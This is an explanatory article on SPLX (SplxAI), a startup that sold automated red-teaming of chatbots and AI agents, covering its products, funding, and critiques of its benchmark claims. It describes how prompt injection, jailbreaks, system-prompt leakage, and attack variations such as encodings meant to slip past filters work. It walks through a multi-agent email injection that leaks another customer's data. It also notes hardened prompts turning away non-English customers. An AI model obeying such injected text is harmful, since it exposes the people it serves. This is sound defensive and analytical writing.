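# SPLX (SplxAI): the AI red-teaming startup bought by Zscaler

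## The founding of SplxAI and its first testing product, 2023–2024

SplxAI was a startup with Croatian founders that sold automated security testing for chatbots and other applications built on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. It changed its name to SPLX in July 2025, and the cloud security company Zscaler bought it on October 31 of that year. Zscaler (2025) announced the purchase on November 3 and said that SPLX's tools would extend the Zero Trust Exchange, its cloud platform that checks each connection between users, devices and applications.

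SplxAI's business was red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, with the owner's permission. Security consultants had long tested networks and websites this way by hand. SplxAI applied the method to applications that answer in ordinary language and automated most of the work.

### Why a chatbot needs its own tests

A bank might put a support chatbot on its website that runs on a general-purpose language model. The bank's developers steer the model with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions given to the model before any user writes to it. The prompt might tell the model to answer questions about accounts and cards, to quote fees only from the official price list, and never to recommend investments or reveal the instructions themselves. An ordinary software scanner can find an outdated component on the web server, or a form that passes raw text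 to the database. It cannot check the system prompt, because the rules are plain sentences and whether the model follows them depends on what the customer types.

The model reads the system prompt and the customer's message as one stream of text, with no firm separation between instructions and data. This allows prompt injection, in which text in the model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. If the bank's chatbot also reads uploaded letters, a letter can contain such text, and the customer who uploads it may not know. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its rules forbid, which here might be the investment tip. The two overlap considerably, and not all vendors distinguish them the same way. The security testing firm Synack defines prompt injection as an input that produces an undesirable output, which also covers most jailbreaks.

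Some failures don't require an attacker. A bank's chatbot might go off topic and answer a customer's question about a rival's mortgages or next month's election under the bank's logo. It might also invent a fee, an error called a "hallucination".

NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) traces these weaknesses to the models' inherent flexibility with ordinary language, which attackers exploit. There is usually no single faulty line of code to patch. Replies also vary between attempts, so a message that fails once may work later, and any change to the system prompt or model can invalidate an earlier result. Testers therefore have to try many phrasings, repeat them, and test again after each change. This is a decent argument for automation, and SplxAI used it to sell its product. In a March 2025 press release, the company said manual evaluation cost five times as much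 as automated testing, but it did not show the calculation.

### The founders

Kristian Kamber, the chief executive, came from sales. GoGloby's interview *Meet Kristian Kamber, CEO & Co-Founder at SplxAI* covers a decade of work in Germany, Dubai and the United States, the last two and a half years in a leading role at Zscaler, which bought SPLX in 2025. His first sales job was in telecommunications, according to the podcast episode *CEO Kris Kamber on Founder Lessons from Sales and AI Security* (McNulty, 2025), in which Kamber said he met his co-founder through a conversation on a plane.

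That co-founder was Ante Gojsalić, whom SplxAI's *About Us* lists as chief technology officer. His earlier career is much harder to trace. The software directory aifun.cc describes him as an AI consultant, but its entry mistakenly lists SplxAI's first funding round as two rounds, so it is weak evidence.

In its March 2025 release, SplxAI described a founding team of executives with backgrounds at Zscaler and Cisco. It said its wider staff included winners of hacking contests run with Wiz, a cloud security company, and Black Hat, a security conference. Kamber had worked at Zscaler, but the company did not say who had worked at Cisco. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that many of the founding team were former AI red teamers from Cisco, Zscaler and Wiz. SiliconANGLE seems to have misread the release, which mentions Wiz as a contest host, not an employer. "Red teamer" also does not fit Kamber, who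 worked in sales.

Sources disagree on the founding year. The company gave 2023, as did SecurityWeek's *Zscaler Acquires AI Security Company SPLX* and most other coverage. The Recursive's *Croatia's SplxAI Raises €1.8M to Enhance AI Chatbot Security*, from the time of the first round, says the founders started "earlier this year", meaning 2024. The outlet repeated that date in *Croatian-founded SplxAI Closes €6.5M Seed Round Led by Bulgarian LAUNCHub Ventures* and in its coverage of the sale. Kamber told GoGloby that the founders funded the work themselves for half a year before a Swiss entrepreneur made the first investment. The accounts would be consistent if the founders began work in 2023 and registered the company in 2024, but that is a guess, and 2023 is the better-supported date.

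SplxAI is probably best described as a US-based company with Croatian founders, as in AIN's *Croatian-founded startup SplxAI raises $7M in a seed round* (2025). In September 2024, trade outlets placed it in three cities: New York in Vestbee's *Warsaw-based Inovo.vc leads $2M pre-seed investment for New York's SplxAI* (2024), London in FinSMEs' *SplxAI Raises $2M in Pre-Seed Funding*, and Zagreb in a CEE Legal Matters notice about the law firm on the deal. The evidence for London is the weakest. SplxAI's own press releases carried the dateline of Dover, Delaware, and Kamber signed the announcement of the sale as head of "SPLX Inc." He told GoGloby that product development was centralized in Croatia, while sales staff had to be near customers.

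### The pre-seed round

SplxAI announced its first venture funding, $2 million, on September 10, 2024. The Warsaw firm Inovo.vc led the round. South Central Ventures, from Belgrade, and Runtime Ventures, which backs very young security companies, also invested. So did two angel investors who had built and sold software companies, BetterCloud founder David Politis and Segasec founder Elad Schulman. Kamber (2024), in *SplxAI raises $2M in Pre-Seed funding round*, said the money would speed up product development, enlarge the team and scale operations. Arghire, in *SplxAI Raises $2 Million to Protect AI Chatbot Apps*, added that the focus would be on the US market.

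A demonstration seems to have won over the lead investor. Karol Lasota, a principal at Inovo.vc, wrote on LinkedIn that the founders had cracked the chatbot of a well-funded American company and extracted sensitive data within minutes. Lasota named neither the company nor the kind of data, and as an investor he had a reason to praise SplxAI. The Recursive, crediting Sky News, mentioned a second case from the same period, in which SplxAI found ethnic bias in an IKEA assistant's answers. Such stories could help the startup stand out from its competitors, which Kamber estimated at about a hundred.

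### A test with Probe

The product was called Probe, and SplxAI said it launched in August 2024. According to FinSMEs, its intended buyers were chief information security officers at large enterprises. The fullest account of how Probe works is SplxAI's online user manual, which the company kept updating, so some of the features described below were added after the launch.

The bank's developers first connect Probe to the bare language model, to the bank's own programming interface, or to a messaging service such as WhatsApp or Slack on which the chatbot runs. A test of the bare model covers only the model and its system prompt, while a test through the bank's interface also passes through any filters and document search the bank has added, as a real customer's message would. To test through the interface, the developers supply its web address and a sample request with marked slots for the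 attack message and a session number. The session number lets Probe hold a conversation over several turns.

Next they describe the target in Probe by entering its purpose, its default language, the number of requests it can handle per minute, and whether it accepts images, voice or documents as well as text. They also specify whether the chatbot is public or internal and whether it uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents fetched at the time of the question. The bank's chatbot looks up fees in a price list, so it counts as public with RAG. That label sets each risk's default weight in the final score, and the bank can change the weights.

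The developers then choose which risks to test. Each risk has its own test module, also called a probe, which they tailor to their application before switching it on. An entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, evidently written by the company itself, judging by the chatty tone, lists prompt injection, jailbreaks, social engineering, bias, profanity, off-topic conversations and hallucination among the weaknesses the product detects. The bank would want most of these modules, plus the one for context leakage, which covers leaks of the system prompt and other hidden material. To test its ban on investment advice, it could write a custom module by listing allowed and banned behavior.

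Probe now generates the attacks. It starts from a database that SplxAI says it filled from hacking contests, open sources and its own research, and it builds each test case out of three parts:

- The *strategy* sets the order of events and decides which messages each component gets to see. Some strategies open several conversations in a row and use what they learned in one to refine the next.
- The *red teamer* is an instruction to a language model on how to write the attack from the material at hand.
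- The *variation* is a last change to the wording, such as a translation or an encoding that people cannot read, meant to raise the success rate or to slip past filters.

A language model writes the attacks, so those on the bank are about cards and overdrafts, and those on an insurer would be about claims.

Probe sends the attacks and marks each test case as passed, failed or in error. A case fails if the attack exposes the weakness, so a pass means only that this attempt did not expose it. Probe includes a written explanation and the full conversation with every verdict, so a developer can check whether they agree with it.

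SplxAI disclosed least about grading. The manual refers to "detectors" but doesn't specify whether they are fixed rules, language models or both, and gives no error rate. This hardly matters for some weaknesses. SplxAI's *Proby & Probe* (2024) tests the tool against a chatbot with a secret code in its system prompt, which only six human challengers had extracted. Grading that test only requires checking whether the reply contains the code. The bank's ban on investment advice is harder to grade. If the chatbot remarks that many savers of the customer's age choose a certain fund, two compliance officers could easily disagree about whether that is a recommendation.

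Small grading errors also matter more when real failures are rare. Suppose Probe runs 500 test cases against the bank and 10 of the replies break a rule. If the detectors catch all 10 but also flag 2% of the 490 harmless replies, the report will list about 20 failures, half of them false. SplxAI had a fair reason to keep its attack database private, since publishing it would help attackers and competitors, but that reason does not apply to the grader's accuracy.

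Probe uses the verdicts to compute an overall risk score based on the number, severity and expected probability of failures. The manual does not give the formula. According to its product page, Probe can also map the findings to public frameworks. The best known is the OWASP LLM Top 10, the Open Web Application Security Project's list of ten common security risks in language-model applications. Others include MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, and the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST. If the bank's chatbot gave away its instructions, the failure would go under "system prompt leakage" in the 2025 OWASP list, which would help an auditor find the result but add no evidence for it.

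### Hardening the system prompt

For each weakness, the bank gets a list of remedies written by SplxAI's red team, and it can send the findings to its issue tracker. Probe can partly carry out one of these remedies itself: prompt hardening, which means rewriting a system prompt so that known attacks succeed less often. SplxAI later added a tool for this to the platform, and on December 18, 2024, it published a long article by Gojsalić on the method.

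The developers select the modules whose failures worry them and paste in the current system prompt. The tool uses the test results to write a new version, highlights the changes and gives the purpose of each. In SplxAI's example, one change strengthens the instruction not to mention or recommend competitors. For the bank, the tool might define what counts as investment advice and tell the chatbot to follow the same rules when a customer claims to be a bank employee. The developers copy the new prompt into the chatbot and run the test again. They can also schedule repeat tests or have them run automatically whenever a programmer changes the application.

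The method takes little time or money, but it only lowers the odds of a successful attack, because the new rules sit in the same stream of text as the attacker's messages. Many companies therefore also use a guardrail, a filter that checks a model's inputs or outputs while it runs and blocks those that break a policy. Hardening can also make a chatbot too restrictive. A chatbot with strict rules about investments may start to refuse honest questions about a fund's fees, and a test made only of attacks would count that refusal as a pass. Probe has a separate module that could catch this problem. The bank uploads questions with their correct answers, and the tool rephrases the questions and checks the replies.

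The second test's results also need careful interpretation. Probe writes new attacks for each run, but it draws them from the same strategies and variations whose results shaped the new prompt. Some of any improvement will therefore come from fitting the prompt to the test. Attacks based on different strategies and variations would give a better idea of the remaining improvement. SPLX published its own before-and-after measurements on commercial models in 2025.

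### From "hundreds" of attacks to 5,000

Published counts of SplxAI's attack scenarios varied. Kamber's September 2024 announcement cited "hundreds". Less than a month later, the analyst firm Intellyx's *Splx* (2024) cited "thousands of possible attacks". The company's undated "About Us" page claimed more than 1,000 "unique attack scenarios", and its March 2025 press release again cited "hundreds". By November 2025, SPLX (2025) claimed more than 5,000 scenarios, and Zscaler used the same figure for what it called attack simulations.

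The product surely grew over those fourteen months, but these numbers don't show by how much, because the company never defined the unit. Depending on what was counted, "hundreds" and "thousands" could both have been true in the same month. Each Probe test case combines one strategy, one red teamer and one variation, so 5 strategies, 10 red teamers and 20 variations (invented figures) allow 5 × 10 × 20 = 1,000 combinations. Adding ten variations, such as ten more languages, would bring the total to 1,500 without any new idea for an attack.

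The vulnerability count on the "About Us" page has the same weakness. SplxAI reported finding more than 100,000 in more than 300 tested applications, an average of roughly 330 each. Few chatbots can have 330 separate flaws. The company more likely counted every failed test case. If so, one badly worded rule in the bank's system prompt could add dozens to the total.

The bank also needs to know about coverage, meaning whether Probe tries the attacks that would work on its chatbot. Sending 5,000 rewordings of a typed message does not test for a hostile instruction inside an uploaded letter. The early marketing also overstated coverage. Kamber's announcement described a tool that could already attack through voice, images, video and documents, while the undated product page marked documents as coming "soon".

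A better measure would be the share of deliberately planted flaws that Probe finds in an application. Alternatively, skilled people could attack a chatbot after Probe had tested it and count the flaws Probe missed. Even a list of the risks Probe tests for would be more useful than a total. Synack, for instance, tells customers that it tests for eight of the ten OWASP risks. This is coarse, since a single attack is enough to count a category as tested, but buyers can see that two are missing.

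## Funding, customers and new products for AI agents, 2025

SplxAI announced its second funding round on March 26, 2025, seven months after it launched Probe. LAUNCHub Ventures, a Bulgarian fund that backs young companies in Central and South-Eastern Europe, led the $7 million seed round. Inovo, Runtime Ventures and South Central Ventures, which had joined the pre-seed round, invested again. The new investors were Rain Capital, a security-focused venture firm, and DNV Ventures, the investment arm of the Norwegian certification company DNV. SecurityWeek's *SplxAI Raises $7 Million for AI Security Platform* puts the total raised at $9 million.

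Stan Sirakov, a general partner at LAUNCHub, joined the board. Sandy Dunn became chief information security officer and was to lead work on a governance, risk and compliance product to help companies show auditors and regulators that they follow the rules. Dunn came from the same post at Brand Engagement Network, which SplxAI named as a customer in the same press release.

Sirakov called SplxAI "the only vendor with a plan for managing this risk at scale", although Kamber had counted about a hundred competitors. Chenxi Wang of Rain Capital argued that companies would need rigorous automated testing because they wanted generative AI while the technology was still immature. Nermina Ek, who led the deal for DNV, praised the team and how quickly it had reached Fortune 500 companies. DNV also had a commercial motive, since its own security business planned to work with SplxAI. SiliconANGLE's *SplxAI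 gets $7M to block prompt injection attacks on AI agents* (2025) carried the most detached comment, from Holger Mueller of Constellation Research, who thought the startup could win a decent share of IT spending fairly quickly because demand for agents was high. None of them cited a test of how well the product worked.

### Customers and growth

SplxAI named four customers in March: the professional services firm KPMG, the Croatian communications company Infobip, the workplace search company Glean, and Brand Engagement Network. DNV counted more than 20 enterprise customers since the launch. In July, Deloitte partner Michael Mosaad endorsed the product and said it would help Deloitte adopt AI safely across its global operations. He gave no figures and did not say which systems Deloitte had tested.

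These are respectable customers for a company that had been selling its product for less than a year. Dunn's move to SPLX makes Brand Engagement Network a less independent reference, but it also suggests that Dunn, as the customer's head of security, thought well of the startup.

SplxAI reported 127% quarter-over-quarter growth since August 2024, but its press release did not specify what had grown. SiliconANGLE called it revenue, which is plausible, but customers or contracts would also fit the company's wording. SplxAI also published no revenue base, so the rate does not show how large the company was. Growth of 127% a quarter multiplies the starting figure by about 5.2 in two quarters and 26.6 in four. A startup with $50,000 of revenue in its first quarter would reach about $258,000 two quarters later, and one that began with $1 million would reach about $5.2 million.

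SPLX (2025) claimed 160% growth for the second quarter of 2025, again without giving the starting figure. It also claimed five new, unnamed Fortune 500 customers and a 100% success rate in "bake-offs and champion-led POCs". A bake-off is a trial against competing products, and a champion-led proof of concept is one that somebody inside the buying company is already pushing for. SPLX did not say how many trials there were, and winning three out of three, for example, would be weak evidence about the product.

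The only customer story on SPLX's *Customer case studies* page is about Infobip. According to SPLX's *Infobip Reduced Security Testing Effort by 90%*, the platform cut the time Infobip spent on manual red teaming by more than 90% and let it deploy AI assistants up to 12 times faster. SPLX did not give the hours or deployment times from before or after, or describe what the tests found. The saved time is a benefit, but it doesn't show how well the platform finds flaws. SplxAI had also announced Infobip as a partner, so Infobip had some interest in the startup's success.

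The number 12 also appears in a banner below SplxAI's *Introducing Agentic Radar* (2025), a post about a different product. The banner advertises "12x accelerated deployments" without saying "up to" or naming a customer. If that figure came from Infobip, SplxAI was presenting the best result at one customer as a general one.

### Why agents widen the problem

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools and take actions over several steps. When an attacker tricks an ordinary chatbot, the damage is usually limited to what the chatbot writes. An agent can also send a message, change a record or start a payment.

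Suppose the bank adds two agents. The first reads customers' emails and passes each request to the second, which can query the account database. The second agent returns the answer, and the first emails it to the customer. An attacker sends a complaint about a lost card and adds a line, supposedly from the fraud department, asking for another customer's address and balance. If the first agent passes that line on, the second receives it from inside the bank's system, with nothing to show that an outsider wrote it. The second agent runs the query, and the first emails the result to the attacker.

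Kamber described this pattern in MSSP Alert's *Startup SPLX Expands AI Security Platform with Runtime Protection Tool*. He said the worry in traditional software is a bad input at the edge, but in a system of several agents, the input can pass from one agent to the next and grow into a "chained exploit".

Probe could send the bank such an email and check the reply. But a tester who sees only the replies may not know that the database exists, and so may never ask about it. SplxAI therefore argued that testing agents required a map of the system as well as tests from the outside.

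### How Agentic Radar works

SplxAI released Agentic Radar, a free, open-source tool for drawing such maps, on March 10, 2025. It uses static code analysis, which reads a program's source code without running it.

SplxAI's *Scanning n8n Workflows with Agentic Radar* (2025) uses the example of an agent, built in n8n, that answers questions about a user's calendar. n8n is a service for assembling automations from blocks on a screen. It can export an automation as a text file that lists the blocks, called nodes, and the connections between them. The file for this example has five nodes: the incoming chat message, the agent, the language model, a memory and Google Calendar. Agentic Radar sorts the nodes by type, graphs their connections, and matches the tools to known risks.

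For the bank, the graph would run from the mailbox through the two agents to the database. The report would list each tool's known risks, the matching entries in OWASP's lists, and suggested fixes. SplxAI said the tool also exposes links that lack a filter, which here would likely include the link between the two agents. The bank could add a filter there to look for instructions hidden in the email, or restrict each query to the sender's own account. The restriction is the stronger fix because it works even when nobody recognizes the attack.

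The matching is fairly coarse. The official download page, PyPI's *Agentic Radar*, describes a table that links the tools Agentic Radar finds to known vulnerabilities. A warning therefore means that tools of this type carry a certain risk, but does not show that an attacker could exploit this particular one. In SplxAI's example, the calendar tool can only fetch events, but the company derived the tool's risks from its connection to an outside service.

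Reading code also cannot show how a model will behave. The graph can show that text from a stranger's email may reach the database agent, but not whether the agent would obey it once in a thousand attempts or half the time. Nor can it show how many attacks an existing filter stops. Some relevant facts may not be in the code. If the bank filters its email through an outside service, the scan could wrongly report that the filter is missing. If the database itself limits what the second agent may look up, the danger is smaller than the graph suggests.

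SplxAI later added a second command that runs the agents and sends them attacks to test for prompt injection, leaks of personal data, harmful content and fake news. A language model judges the replies. The command works only for systems built with OpenAI's Agents SDK. The scan itself supports five frameworks, which are toolkits for building agents: OpenAI Agents, CrewAI, LangGraph, AutoGen and n8n. For all five, it also detects MCP servers, programs that give agents tools or data through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. Automatic prompt hardening works for OpenAI Agents, CrewAI and AutoGen.

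A March 2025 copy of Agentic Radar's documentation, in Ecosyste.ms' *splx-ai/agentic-radar*, says that everything runs locally. The later version on PyPI limits this promise to the main scan, because the optional hardening feature can send system prompts, which may contain confidential rules, to an outside language model.

On April 16, SplxAI announced that it would build Agentic Radar into its paid platform within 30 days. Kamber cited 405 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the company counted more than 700 by September. Stars are more like bookmarks than a count of users, but they suggest that developers had noticed the tool. Gojsalić promised in September that the free version would continue with "fresh updates of its own". Beam's *Is splx-ai/agentic-radar still actively maintained?* (2026), an automated tracker, dates the last change to November 27, 2025, less than a month after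 the sale to Zscaler.

### A new name and a guardrail

SplxAI changed its name to SPLX on July 30, 2025, and launched AI Runtime Protection the same day. Until then, the company had mostly looked for weaknesses for its customers to fix. The new product was a guardrail for inputs and outputs.

Customers write their own rules in ordinary language, for instance to keep a chatbot off politics, and decide how strict each filter is. They can also review a log of blocked messages. According to SPLX's *AI Runtime Protection* page, the log includes "similarity scores", which suggests at least some filters compare each message with known examples.

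SPLX did not explain the scoring further, but guardrails of this kind tend to work similarly. OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts*, the documentation for a comparable filter, describes a confidence score between 0 and 1 and a threshold that the developer sets, which is 0.7 in the example. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless messages.

Suppose the bank's chatbot gets 10,000 messages a day, 20 of them attacks (all figures here are invented). On a strict setting, the guardrail stops 18 attacks but also blocks 2% of legitimate messages, about 200 a day. On a lenient setting, it blocks only 0.1%, about 10 a day, but stops just 12 attacks. For a chatbot that only quotes fees, the bank might well choose the lenient setting and accept a few embarrassing replies. It would probably be stricter with the agent that can query accounts, where a single missed attack could expose a customer's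 data.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared several commercial guardrails and found that they often misclassified harmless requests to review computer code. They also let through some attacks disguised as role-play or phrased indirectly. SplxAI had made a similar complaint in March, saying that many guardrails were poorly trained and ended up either too permissive or too restrictive.

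Oddly, SPLX gave no error rates for its guardrail in the July announcement, on the product page or in the data sheet summary. On the product page, SPLX promised that customers could adjust the filters to reduce false alarms "without compromising coverage". Moving a threshold cannot normally do that, because fewer false alarms mean more missed detections, and only a better detector reduces both. The data sheet summary more realistically describes balancing safety and usability. SPLX also promised "near-zero latency" without giving a number. Lakera, a competitor, tells customers in its manual to expect a false positive rate of about 0.1% and a delay under 150 milliseconds. Those are the vendor's targets, not independent measurements, but a buyer can check them.

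SPLX's customers could have measured the product's errors themselves. The release notes in SPLX's *August 2025* (2025) describe a "playground" for trying out settings. The bank could have fed it a few thousand old customer messages to count the false alarms, then attacks from a source other than SPLX to count the misses. The product may not have lasted long under its own name. The mid-2026 index of SplxAI's *AI Security Docs* has no page for it, though it lists a tool that writes policies for Zscaler's own guardrail.

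The July launch also included Analyze with AI, which groups the successful attacks from a Probe test by method and gives each group a success rate, real examples and suggested fixes. SPLX said a test could produce thousands of successful attacks, which left security teams unsure what to fix first. If 60 attacks on the bank's chatbot succeeded and 50 of them were translations of the same trick, the bank would have one main problem to solve. SPLX's description also supports the suspicion that its total of 100,000 vulnerabilities counted successful attacks rather than separate flaws.

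### An inventory of a company's AI

AI Asset Management followed on September 10, 2025. Kamber said most large companies did not know which models and agents they were running. A bank's card department might have built a chatbot on one model while its mortgage team was testing agents on another, without the security team knowing about either.

The product's core is an AI bill of materials, a list of the AI models a company uses. When researchers find a weakness in a model, the company can look up which of its applications depend on that model. According to SPLX's *Introducing AI Asset Management* (2025), the product also maps agents and their tools with technology from Agentic Radar, scans MCP servers for vulnerabilities, and checks which guardrails are in place. It sorts the findings under standards and laws such as the information security standard ISO 27001 and the EU AI Act.

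SPLX overstated the list's coverage when it said the list captured "every model running across the enterprise". The product page advertised connections to cloud providers, data platforms and code repositories, but *Scan For AI Assets*, part of SPLX's user manual, lists only GitHub and GitLab as places the product can scan. The scan would therefore find a model called by code stored there, but it would miss an employee pasting customer letters into a public chatbot, because that leaves no trace in a repository. Some MCP servers also require authorization, and the customer has to connect them and then repeat the scan manually.

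SPLX scores each model on the list for security, safety and "business alignment", using its own benchmark tests. The scores could help the bank choose between models, but they don't cover what the bank has built with a model. A chatbot that quotes fees and an agent that can open customer accounts would get the same scores if they ran on the same model.

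## What SPLX's tests of commercial models found, 2025

In 2025 the company also used Probe to attack newly released language models and published the results on its blog. The security news site CyberScoop covered three of these tests: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in April, xAI's Grok 4 in July and OpenAI's GPT-5 in August. On June 16, SplxAI (2025) announced LLM Benchmarks, which gave paying customers side-by-side comparisons of many models. Kamber called the choice of model "one of the most important security decisions" for a company building with generative AI.

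All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. Their scores tell a buyer nothing about the models of late 2026.

### Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14 without a safety report because it did not consider the model a frontier system. SplxAI published *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025) eight days later. The researchers wrote a system prompt for an invented financial services chatbot and hardened the prompt with SplxAI's own tool. They also planted a fake administrator login and payment token in it to see whether the model would leak them. Probe then ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against both GPT-4.1 and the older GPT-4o. The scenarios covered 11 risk categories, including leaks of the system prompt, harmful content, phishing, profanity, mentions of competitors and off-topic requests.

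With the unchanged prompt, GPT-4.1 had "more than 2x" as many failures according to the post's summary, but three times as many according to its main text. Editing the prompt to follow OpenAI's advice for GPT-4.1 did not help. The clearest gap was in off-topic and misuse requests, of which GPT-4o completed about 9% and GPT-4.1 nearly 30%. SplxAI argued that GPT-4.1 did worse because it follows explicit instructions more literally, and no developer can list everything a chatbot should refuse. Some of the failures were harmless, such as answering trivia questions or converting units.

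The researchers finally wrote a new prompt for GPT-4.1 from scratch, and the model then rejected most of the attacks. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* cites SplxAI data scientist Dominik Jurinčić's estimate that the work took four to five hours. SplxAI did not try the new prompt on GPT-4o and acknowledged that it had looked only at security, not at how well the chatbot still served customers.

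The test does not establish that GPT-4.1 was less secure than GPT-4o, since the first prompt had been designed for GPT-4o. It does suggest that a company that changes models but keeps its old prompt can lose protection without noticing. In reply to CyberScoop, an OpenAI spokesperson did not address the figures but pointed to company policies that focus on severe harms and on models more powerful than the current frontier.

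### Grok 4 and GPT-5 under three prompts

The later tests ran each model with no system prompt, with a basic one like those an average software company might use, and with one hardened by SPLX's tool. Each model got scores from 0 to 100 for security (jailbreaks, prompt injection and access to sensitive data), safety (harmful content) and business alignment (staying on topic and not promoting competitors). The GPT-5 test added a category for hallucination and trustworthiness.

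SplxAI's *Grok 4 Without Guardrails?* (2025) appeared on July 14, five days after Grok 4's release. SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) appeared on August 8, one day after GPT-5's release. Each reports more than 1,000 attack scenarios.

| Model and test | System prompt | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, July | None | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| | Basic | 90.74 | 98.81 | 86.18 |
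| | Hardened | 93.60 | 100.00 | 98.20 |
| GPT-5, August | None | 2.26 | 13.57 | 1.74 |
| | Basic | 43.27 | 57.15 | 43.06 |
| | Hardened | 55.40 | 51.57 | 67.32 |
| GPT-4o, August | None | 81.95 | 20.06 | 0.00 |
| | Basic | 52.37 | 94.54 | 72.03 |
| | Hardened | 94.40 | 97.62 | 98.82 |

SplxAI concluded that Grok 4 was unsuitable for companies when run without a system prompt and "fully enterprise-ready" with a hardened one. But the basic prompt produced most of the improvement, and hardening added less than three points on security. CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok's newest model is a huge mistake* called the extra security and safety gains marginal. The article includes no reply from xAI.

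SPLX claimed that hardening brought GPT-5 to "enterprise-grade safety levels", but the scores in its own table contradict this. Although security and business alignment improved, safety fell by more than five points and the overall score fell from 57 to 55. A simple average of the four categories rose from about 61 to about 69, so the overall score probably gives safety much more weight than security or business alignment. In its post, SPLX did not explain the weights or specify which GPT-5 model it tested, although OpenAI distinguished between a main model and a "thinking" model in its own safety evaluations.

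CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025) quotes Microsoft as ranking GPT-5's safety profile among the strongest of any OpenAI model, nearly the opposite of SPLX's conclusion. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had tested GPT-5 with StrongReject, an academic jailbreak benchmark, and was continually improving its safeguards. OpenAI had also reported more than 9,000 hours of red teaming by over 400 outside testers and experts. Gojsalić replied that Microsoft and OpenAI had "probably" run narrow tests that were "not industry relevant".

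Microsoft and SPLX could both be right about what they measured. Microsoft's examples were malware and fraud, while SPLX also counted it as a failure when a chatbot strayed from its subject. SPLX's worst scores were for a model that had no instructions.

### What the scores measure

A model without a system prompt has no instructions about which company it represents, what subject to cover or which competitors to avoid, so a business alignment score near zero is almost guaranteed. The bank's deployed chatbot always runs with a prompt, and probably with filters and limits on what it can look up. SplxAI itself had written in *System Prompt Hardening* (2024) that tests of bare models often reveal "far more gaps than are relevant" to the assistants built on them. Scores from bare models are still of some use to a developer who wants to know how much depends on the prompt.

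Scores from tests without a system prompt are a poor baseline for measuring improvement. GPT-4o's security score fell from 81.95 to 52.37 when it received a basic system prompt. SPLX's *Can Claude Opus 4.1 Be Secured for Enterprise Use?* (2025) attributes the same pattern in that model to attacks that can run only when there is a system prompt, such as attempts to extract it. The scores with and without a prompt therefore come from different sets of attacks.

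Comparisons between posts are even less reliable. GPT-4o without a prompt scored 33.78 on security in the July post and 81.95 in the August one, while its safety score barely changed. SPLX didn't explain the difference. It may have changed the attacks, the weights or the grader, or OpenAI may have updated the model. GPT-5 trails GPT-4o on security by about 80 points using the August score, but by about 32 using the July one.

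The scores are also not pass rates, because a failure in a high-risk category lowers the score more than one in a low-risk category, according to SPLX's *Model Benchmarks*. The United Nations University overlooked this when it wrote that GPT-5, which had an overall score of 11, "failed 89% of security tests". The 89% is 100 minus a weighted score that covered more than security. SPLX made this mistake more likely by writing many of its scores with percent signs.

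The scores also depend on Probe's grader, whose error rate is unknown. Customers can change its verdicts between passed and failed, according to SPLX's *Test Case Results*. Giskard (2026), which makes a similar scanner, found that its automated judges raised false alarms and missed context, and began checking them against human verdicts. A constant error rate would affect all models similarly, but a grader might misclassify one model's style of refusal more often than another's.

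### How much prompt hardening helped

SplxAI's most detailed figures on hardening come from its December 2024 article. The company tested two mock travel assistants and measured the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that made the system misbehave. On the first, the rate fell from 66% (1,319 of 1,987 attacks) before hardening to 22% (353 of 1,610) afterwards. On the second, which started with a somewhat better prompt, it fell from 68% to 15%.

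These are large reductions, even allowing for the different number of attacks in each run. But the starting prompts were weak. The first instructed the assistant to handle "a wide range of tasks", which gave it little basis for refusing an off-topic request. Both hardened prompts still contained the secret key to a pricing tool. Moving the key into the application's code would have kept the model from leaking it.

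Part of the improvement also came from a restriction that affected ordinary customers. The new prompts told the assistants to ask customers to rephrase any question that was not in English. This blocks attacks in translation, one of Probe's standard variations, but it would also turn away a customer who asked in Croatian about a hotel. SplxAI nevertheless reported "No Functional Loss", saying it had checked that the assistants still answered permitted questions, but it gave no numbers. Its 2025 posts on model tests also didn't report how many harmless questions the models refused. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that counts answers to harmless requests alongside refusals of harmful ones.

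The benefit of hardening also varied widely between models, so a bank could not assume that a method that worked on one would work on another. In SplxAI's *We Broke Kimi K2, the New Open Model, in Minutes* (2025), hardening raised the Chinese model's security score only from 44.56 to 59.52, and SplxAI advised against deploying it. A month later, SPLX's *GLM-4.5. Can It Pass the Enterprise AI Security Test* (2025) reported a rise from 54.11 to 95.48 for another Chinese model.

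The biggest doubt is whether a prompt fitted to known attacks would stop new ones. In its Grok 4 post, SplxAI describes a tool that rewrites the prompt and retests it "until the model resists the original attacks", but doesn't say how much the final test overlapped with those attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defenses with attacks adapted to each. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the original evaluations of most had found success rates near zero.

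### Reading a low attack success rate

Suppose an attack on the bank's chatbot succeeds in 1% of tries, and each try is independent of the others. The chance that all 100 tries fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

If an attack succeeds about 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in 10 tries and over 99% in 500. At the 15% rate that SplxAI measured on its second hardened assistant, the chance in 10 tries is about 80%. A persistent attacker may therefore have a high chance of succeeding even when each attempt is unlikely to work, especially where attempts are free and repeated failures don't get a user blocked.

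Whether this matters depends on how much damage a single success can do. A bank could tolerate its chatbot giving an opinion on football once in 100 tries, but not revealing a password that often, because an attacker needs to see the password only once.

Real tries are rarely independent, and the same average can describe very different situations. A 1% success rate over 1,000 attacks could mean that every attack works one time in a hundred, or that ten attacks always work and the other 990 never do. In the second case, anyone who knows one of the ten needs only a single try, and the bank could remove the whole problem by fixing ten cases. To distinguish the two, a tester has to repeat each attack many times and report its results separately. Attackers also learn from refusals, which would usually make their later tries better than their first.

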